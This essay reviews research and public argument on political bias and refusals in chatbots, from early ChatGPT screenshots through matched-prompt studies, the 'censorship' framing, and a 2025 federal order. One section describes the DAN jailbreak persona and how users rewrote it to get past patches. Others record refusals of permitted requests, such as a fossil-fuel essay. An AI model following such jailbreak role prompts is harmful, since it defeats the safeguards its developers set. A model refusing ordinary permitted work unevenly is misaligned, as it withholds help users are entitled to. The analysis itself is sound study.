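All this is much better evidence than a screenshot, but about a different behaviour. Very few people ask a chatbot to tick "agree" or "disagree", and ChatGPT usually did so only when researchers insisted.

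*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined how forcing a model to choose an option affects its answers. Röttger and colleagues identified 12 earlier studies that had used the Political Compass on language models, 10 of which had forced the model to choose. They removed that instruction and put all 62 propositions to ten models, including two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three of these four OpenAI models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. In a sample of the replies from all ten models that didn't pick an option, most gave arguments for both sides and only 6% were outright refusals.

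They then asked GPT-3.5 to take a clear stance on each proposition in writing, for example in a blog post. On 19 of the 62, it mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in writing. Two thirds of the changes on economic questions went from left to right. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its position on the Compass further than the distance between Biden and Trump.

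ChatGPT still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. So the criticism weakens any claim about *how far* left ChatGPT was, but has much less effect on the claim that it leaned left when forced to choose. Rozado later gave 11 quizzes to 24 chatbots for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), and most of the chatbots also came out left of centre.

Forced answers could also contradict each other. Brookings gave ChatGPT an assertion and then its opposite, each three times in a fresh chat, and allowed only "Support" or "Not support". ChatGPT consistently took the left-leaning side on abortion, single-payer healthcare and taxes on high incomes. But it replied "Not support" both when told that a universal basic income would be good policy and when told that it would be bad. Someone who tried only one of those two assertions would have wrongly concluded that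 ChatGPT clearly favored or opposed the policy.

The political lean measured in newer models also depends on the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave a 75-question Swiss voting questionnaire to 66 models and found the usual lean to the left. He then had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their votes placed them in the centre. Two of them voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

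### Unequal refusals are not slanted answers

The screenshots and the questionnaires measured different things, so neither confirmed the other, though critics in 2023 tended to treat them as if they did. A chatbot can lean left on every questionnaire and still write a poem for anyone who asks. It can also refuse one side's requests more often but describe both sides fairly when it answers.

Brookings recorded a case in which ChatGPT answered both of a pair of questions but showed a slant. Asked whether Biden is a good president and whether Trump was one, it began both replies by claiming to be neutral, then listed "notable accomplishments" for Biden only. By June, The American Mind found that ChatGPT would praise Trump and hedged "almost to a fault" on open questions, yet still sometimes favoured Democratic positions when users made it choose. The lean had apparently outlasted the refusals,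 although the article illustrated the lean with Brookings' results from April.

Rozado's report contains a third kind of evidence, which is better designed than his quizzes but got less attention. OpenAI ran an automatic filter that scored text for hatefulness. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults, then directed each insult at every group on a long list. The filter was more likely to flag an insult to liberals than the identical insult to conservatives, and more likely to flag one about women than one about men. These were matched prompts that differed only in the group named, and the comparison was repeated thousands of times. The political effect was real but modest. The choice of political label accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores, and differences between the insults accounted for the rest. The finding is also limited to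 the filter, which would have no insult to flag in a request for a poem admiring Trump.

Researchers who measure bias in a model's answers can still miss bias in its refusals, because a test that grades the content of answers has nothing to grade when the model declines. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes this as a "coverage limit," though it deals with nationality rather than political party.

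### Measurements since 2025

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes the company's own test, which used about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A grader scored every answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias, one of which was refusing a political question without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which had scored 0.138. Political refusals were rare. Strongly worded liberal questions drew more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

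The grader was a version of GPT-5, applying OpenAI's rules to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the figure doesn't show how often political replies are biased. The test also scores answers one at a time, so it never directly compares a refused request with the matching request about the other political side.

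Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, did make that comparison in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), for which researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair asked for the same kind of help but took opposing political sides. They included requests for stories and persuasive essays, similar to the prompts that conservatives had posted in 2023. A pair counted as even-handed if the model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Meta's Llama 4, which also had the lowest score for even-handedness, 66%.

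Here too, the company's own model, Claude, did the grading. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But two models may agree because they make the same mistakes, so high agreement doesn't show that the grades were accurate. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement relevant to refusals, in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked. The comparison between companies was also slightly uneven, because Claude ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which asked for balance on politics, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none.

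Anthropic released its prompts. Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, ran them on newer models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026).

| Company | Even-handedness, Anthropic, 2025 | Even-handedness, Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
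| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |

Differences of a few points mean little, because the two teams may have used different settings. Grok's fall is too large to dismiss as a difference in settings, and it suggests that a score for one version of a chatbot may not apply to the next. The scores also don't show which side a model favoured.

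Phan and colleagues also wrote a stricter test, with 50 pairs of opposing subjects such as Obama and Reagan. In one example that could have gone viral in 2023, GPT-5.5 wrote an attack on Christianity under ten headings, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a narrower critique. On their measure of whether a model uses the same tone and framing for both sides, no existing model reached 50%. The absolute figures depend on how much difference the grader, again GPT-5.5, counts as bias. The name of their second measure, "Helpfulness Consistency", is misleading because it averages how helpful the answers are. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score about the same as one that half-helped both.

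A chatbot can also treat *users* unequally, which a screenshot wouldn't reveal because the comparison requires responses to different people. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models a short biography of the user along with each political request. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 29.7% of the time, GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the time, and some models hardly refused at all. Two Llama models refused users with conservative biographies more often.

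In the largest recent study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 people rated answers on 20 divisive American issues without knowing which model had written them. People on the liberal side of an issue approved of ordinary answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than people on the conservative side did. GPT had the widest gap, with average approval of 0.72 from liberals and 0.60 from conservatives on a scale from 0 to 1. Approval of Grok's answers was about equal on both sides, but not very high. The study measured slant, so it can't show whether refusals are still unequal, and people may approve of an answer that is wrong. But in an earlier Stanford study, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models (Harrison, 2025), so conservative oversensitivity is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

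When Stray and colleagues told GPT to give each side one short paragraph, the gap almost vanished, with liberals scoring the answers 0.69 and conservatives 0.68.

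## How did refusals come to be called censorship?

The charge of censorship came before any of the famous screenshots. On 3 December 2022, three days after ChatGPT came out, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen tweeted that "AI regulation", "AI ethics", "AI safety" and "AI censorship" were "the same thing". Two minutes later he added, "Censoring AI = censoring people."

Andreessen was complaining about ChatGPT's critics, not about a refusal. Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen's bad AI take* reprints a passage from The Intercept, a news site, which presents his tweets as a reaction to people who were criticising ChatGPT for bias and harm. The Intercept itself complained that ChatGPT refused too little, since its reporter had got the chatbot to propose torturing Iranians. So Andreessen first used the word "censorship" against people who wanted more restrictions, before the existing ones became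 a scandal.

Andreessen argued that "Censoring AI = censoring people" because AI is a tool people use. The Intercept replied that, by his logic, food inspectors who keep tainted meat out of your fridge are censors too. The comparison isn't quite fair, because meat doesn't express anything, and Andreessen's reason has some force. A word processor that refused to type an argument for fossil fuels would interfere with its owner's speech, though a ghostwriter could turn down the same job without interfering with anyone's. ChatGPT resembles both, since the user brings the idea, ChatGPT supplies nearly all the words, and OpenAI gets the blame for them. Andreessen's claim is therefore true of a word processor but not of ChatGPT.

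On 16 December, Musk said that training AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie. Prakash took this as opposition to any filter on ChatGPT's answers. Telling people something false is different from withholding information from them, but critics later used the charges of lying and censorship more or less interchangeably.

"Safety" was an equally loose term, and Andreessen's tweet treated its different meanings as one. Bernard (2023), a former content moderator, distinguished three that January in *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk*. Some people meant preventing a future superintelligent AI from endangering humanity. Others meant stopping AI from repeating the biases in its training data. Content moderators meant stopping it from producing objectionable text, and most of the disputed refusals fall into this third category. Musk had worried about superintelligence for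 years and once called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes", but Bernard suspected that he had little sympathy for content moderation.

### David Sacks and the "safety layer"

In February 2023 David Sacks, a technology investor who knew Elon Musk from PayPal, compared ChatGPT with Twitter. Durden (2023), in *Elon Musk Allegedly Forming New AI Venture To Take On 'Woke' ChatGPT*, quotes him as saying there was "mounting evidence" that OpenAI's "safety layer" was very biased. Sacks added that anyone who thought trust and safety had been bad under "Vijaya or Yoel" should "wait until the AI does it". Vijaya Gadde had been Twitter's head of legal, and Yoel Roth had run trust and safety, the department that decides which posts break the rules. Musk called the thread "very important" on 20 February.

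Durden's article on the blog ZeroHedge describes a video of Sacks without giving its source. The video is probably from episode 116 of All-In, the podcast Sacks hosts with three other investors. All-In (2023) released that episode on 17 February, and a segment on chatbot bias and jailbreaking starts 57 minutes in. The date and subject fit, but Sacks may have written the quoted words in the Twitter thread rather than said them on the show.

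The show notes for All-In Podcast's *E116* link to a blog post calling ChatGPT Democrat propaganda and to an article about Stalin's retouched photographs. According to *All-In E116* (2023), from the unofficial site All-In Podcast Summary, Sacks called control over AI "the power to rewrite history" and "a godlike power", which matches the theme of the Stalin article.

According to Torenberg's *David Sacks' Intellectual Journey*, Sacks called trust and safety Twitter's "euphemistically named censorship department" in an interview recorded well before the 2024 election, and his main evidence was that its head had met regularly with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Officials who pressure a company to remove lawful posts are doing something close to censorship in the old sense. But the ChatGPT screenshots showed no sign that officials were involved, so the most serious part of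 the case against Twitter didn't apply to them.

Sacks exaggerated OpenAI's resemblance to a social media company, but the two did have things in common. Bernard noted that OpenAI had a Head of Trust & Safety who had worked on policy at Facebook and Airbnb, and a content policy that covered much the same ground as a social network's.

### DAN and the "real self"

The DAN persona gave the critics something that looked like the uncensored model. *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (The Washington Post, 2023) identifies its creator only as Walker, a 22-year-old college student. He posted it on Reddit in December 2022 under the title "DAN is my new friend". Other people had tried to turn ChatGPT evil, but Walker said he wanted "just to say, like, 'Be your real self.'"

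The post rose to the top of the ChatGPT forum, and other users shared their own conversations with DAN. Within days, some of them found that it had started refusing questions, including some about covid-19. They suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole. OpenAI wouldn't comment on DAN, but it was updating ChatGPT every week, so they may well have been right. Users rewrote the persona until it worked again and numbered their versions. DAN 5.0, by a user called SessionGloomy, went viral in February and led newspapers to cover DAN.

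Investors' podcasts took up the subject in the same weeks. On 13 February Jason Calacanis, another All-In host, discussed the transparency of OpenAI's filters on his own show, in an episode titled *ChatGPT's alter ego and moderating AI-generated content* (Calacanis, 2023). Four days later All-In discussed DAN and the Trump and Biden poems, according to Summify's *E116*, a machine-written summary that describes DAN as a glimpse of the chatbot's unfiltered output.

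DAN's answers are poor evidence that safety tuning was hiding the model's considered opinions. They included claims that the CIA had killed President Kennedy, that DAN deeply wanted to become a real person, and that AI would escape human control on 21 December 2045, at "exactly 11:11 a.m.", which nobody could know. If tuning had been hiding such opinions, one would expect DAN's answers to be better founded than ChatGPT's, but they read more like the lines of a rebellious robot in a film.

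Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that "these models aren't thinking". By his account, a model asked to play an AI without rules writes whatever such a character would probably say, and invents facts as freely as it breaks rules. Walker got the idea from a forum where people had ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal, or discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a teenage "mean girl", which also suggests that the AI without rules was another role for ChatGPT to play.

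The polite ChatGPT was also a role, learned in fine-tuning, so its defenders couldn't call that the real self either. Tanya Goodin, an AI ethicist, told The Daily Beast that calling ChatGPT "woke" was harmful because it suggested sentience. That objection applies even more to the phrase "be your real self".

Critics could fairly cite DAN as evidence that OpenAI had suppressed answers the model could give. Kevin Liu, a start-up founder who had got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions, told the Post that many safeguards felt "a little tacked-on" to systems that kept their hazardous abilities. But critics had no grounds for thinking that the suppressed answers were truer, or that the model in any sense preferred them.

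### Was "censorship" the right word?

The case for calling refusals censorship is that a few companies decide how chatbots answer, and a great many people may come to depend on the answers. It doesn't require DAN or a conspiracy. Semafor was sceptical of the critics but thought it understandable to worry that ChatGPT would one day replace Google and Wikipedia as the place where most people look things up. That has since become less hypothetical. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* cites research that people click on fewer links when a search gives them an AI summary, and that chatbots can change people's opinions in conversation. In early 2023 the public also couldn't read OpenAI's rules until the company published part of them on 16 February, the day before the All-In episode. The mistakes that became famous nearly all went against conservatives. If a public library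 kept failing to fetch one party's books, under rules that no reader could see, readers would be right to object even if no librarian meant any harm.

Jonathan Greenblatt, who heads the Anti-Defamation League, unexpectedly agreed with the critics about secrecy. He called on AI companies to disclose their training data, their testing standards and who their engineers were, according to *'Woke' vs. 'based'* (Daniel, 2023). Sacks had accused the League of helping companies draw up political blacklists.

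Semafor objected that the critics were fitting a new technology into old arguments about social media. At a social network, tens of thousands of people decide whether to remove posts, but nobody at OpenAI read a request for a Trump poem and turned it down. There was no hidden moderator of the kind some critics seemed to imagine. OpenAI was still responsible, because its reviewers' ratings were also human judgements, made in advance and then applied to everyone. Sacks had already allowed for moderation by a machine with his remark "wait until the AI does it".

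A bigger difference between the two cases is what the user loses. When Twitter deletes a post, other people can no longer read it. When ChatGPT refused Epstein's request, he still had his book and his Twitter account, and the refusal got his case far more attention than the essay would have. "Censorship" is the wrong word here. ChatGPT was behaving more like a reference book with slanted editors, which is a legitimate complaint but a less serious one than censorship.

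OpenAI also had a business reason for the tuning. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which soon began posting racist messages, and shut it down. According to The Washington Post, the goal of ChatGPT's training was to avoid Tay's fate. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander's blog, thought ChatGPT had two goals, to be useful and to "not get OpenAI in trouble for saying racist things".

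The fear was realistic. On 1 February 2023, the day the second Trump poem spread, the legal site Lawfare published an article complaining that ChatGPT "keeps on writing bigoted content" (Gaumond and Wittes, 2023, *It Was Smart for an AI*). The Anti-Defamation League had also got racist answers to questions about Holocaust denial, though it found that the answers improved. A company that fears such headlines will train its model much harder against racism than against unfairness to Republicans, and the model could lean left without anyone intending it.

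Sacks would not have accepted this as a defence. He told Torenberg that tech executives were caught between politicians above them and activist employees below, and consistently gave in. On that view, political pressure works through fear of scandal. He has a point, because a company that only wants to stay out of trouble is letting other people decide what counts as trouble. But the fear of scandal is still evidence against the idea that OpenAI had set out to control what the public could read.

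People who worried about losing control of AI drew the opposite lesson from the same events. Alexander's December 2022 post was about how AI companies couldn't control their AIs. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT extensively on what not to say, and a student with no special access got round that training within a month. If OpenAI couldn't keep a chatbot from musing about Hitler, they saw little reason to trust it with a system that could do serious damage.

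This explanation fits the whole record better than censorship does, because it covers both kinds of failure. ChatGPT refused the fossil-fuel essay, which OpenAI's written guidance said it should write, and as DAN it produced things that OpenAI had tried hard to prevent. A company censoring competently would have avoided both. The critics' worry remains, though, because who chooses the rules matters more as companies get better at controlling their models.

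### From "safety" to "alignment"

Andreessen took up that question in one part of a long essay of 6 June 2023, which mainly argued that AI would not destroy the world and might save it. In that part, he called what he opposed "AI alignment". The best-known critics had used other terms until then.

| Date | Critic | Terms for what they opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2022 | Andreessen | "AI safety", "AI ethics", "AI regulation" |
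| 16 December 2022 | Musk | training AI to be "woke" |
| February 2023 | Sacks | "safety layer", "trust and safety" |
| June 2023 | Andreessen | "AI alignment", "trust and safety" |
| October 2023 | Andreessen | "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" |

Among these three men, the change came between February and June 2023, but it was never complete. Less prominent critics may have made it sooner. The October entry comes from a later manifesto, in which Andreessen listed the ideas he blamed for demoralising society. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called it "a literal enemies list".

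In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone had called their subject "AI safety", and that the name had recently changed to "AI alignment", the term of people worried about hate speech and misinformation. This is mostly wrong, because researchers who feared extinction had been using "alignment" for years before ChatGPT. But they had also helped to develop training on human ratings, which OpenAI then used to keep ChatGPT inoffensive, so an outsider could easily have come to connect the word with refusals. Andreessen's essay did distinguish two groups with different fears, which the December tweet had not.

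He argued that alignment has to be with somebody's values, and that a narrow American coastal elite was choosing them. He accepted that every platform needs some restrictions, such as a ban on incitement to violence. But he thought that once a framework for restriction exists, governments and activists will always demand more, so the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He expected AI to become "the control layer for everything", so he thought the fight over what it may say would matter far more than the fight over social media.

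Andreessen's question about whose values AI should follow is a good one, but his claim that restrictions would inevitably grow has not held up. OpenAI's published rules became more permissive after 2023. Andreessen might answer that complaints like his were the reason, but that would mean more restrictions were not inevitable. Alan Jacobs, an essayist who posted an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, doubted that the people afraid of AI were the same people who wanted speech codes. He noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning that AI will cause human extinction, "ain't exactly woke".

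Any connection between the screenshots and Marc Andreessen's essay is a guess. The screenshots would have been the obvious evidence, but Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, pointed out that the essay gave no specific example of AI censorship.

### From "based AI" to a federal order

The connection is partly on record for Musk, who had publicly replied to the fossil-fuel, Trump and slur screenshots. In late February 2023 The Information reported that he had approached Igor Babuschkin, a former Alphabet researcher, about starting a laboratory to rival OpenAI. Musk then posted a meme in which "based AI" scares off "woke AI" ("based" is conservative slang for the opposite of woke). That spring he spoke of building "TruthGPT", and in July he launched xAI, which makes Grok.

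The claim that the screenshots caused any of this is an inference, which The Daily Beast made cautiously at the time. Musk had other motives. Prakash cites reports that Musk had once offered to lead OpenAI and been turned down, and that ChatGPT's success made him "furious". Musk also objected to OpenAI's pursuit of profit and its closeness to Microsoft.

Musk had promoted Grok as the cure for woke AI. In July 2025, after his company modified it, the chatbot began producing antisemitic propaganda, as the economist Paul Krugman recounts in *The Road to MechaHitler*. Tay had failed in the same way, and the filters were meant to prevent such failures.

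In a December 2024 interview, Andreessen again raised the subject, telling the journalist Bari Weiss that AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning. He said this was "100% intentional", because people at the companies write policies and encode them in the systems. UnHerd (2024) reports that his example was Google's Gemini, which had drawn a black George Washington earlier that year. Gemini supports his argument better than the ChatGPT screenshots do, because Google admitted tuning the tool to show a range of people, which was a deliberate policy. But Google said it had never intended results like that one, and the fossil-fuel refusal had already shown that a written policy can have unintended results.

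The same month, Donald Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI. Fortune (2024) described Sacks's likely agenda as hard to predict, since he had once found "something unsettling" in OpenAI's mission to build an AI as capable as humans. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order did not restrict what companies sell to other customers.

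The order's preamble describes three incidents without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third advised against misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These incidents match 2024 complaints about Gemini, and none comes from the early ChatGPT screenshots. But the second has the same form as the Trump and Biden poems, and the third repeats the bomb puzzle with misgendering as the forbidden act. The screenshots' influence on the order is an inference from these similarities and from Sacks's presence in the White House.

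A government that uses its purchasing power to influence what chatbots say comes closer to censorship than a company that tunes its own product, though any buyer may specify what it wants. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. The dispute continued in June 2026, when Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that Democrats feared the order would tilt AI to the right.

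By mid-2026, the word "censorship" had also spread beyond politics. In an All-In episode from that time, transcribed on Cockatoo, a speaker discussing Anthropic's safeguards warned of "a risk of censorship". He worried that a scientist doing molecular research might trigger them by accident and lose access to the model.
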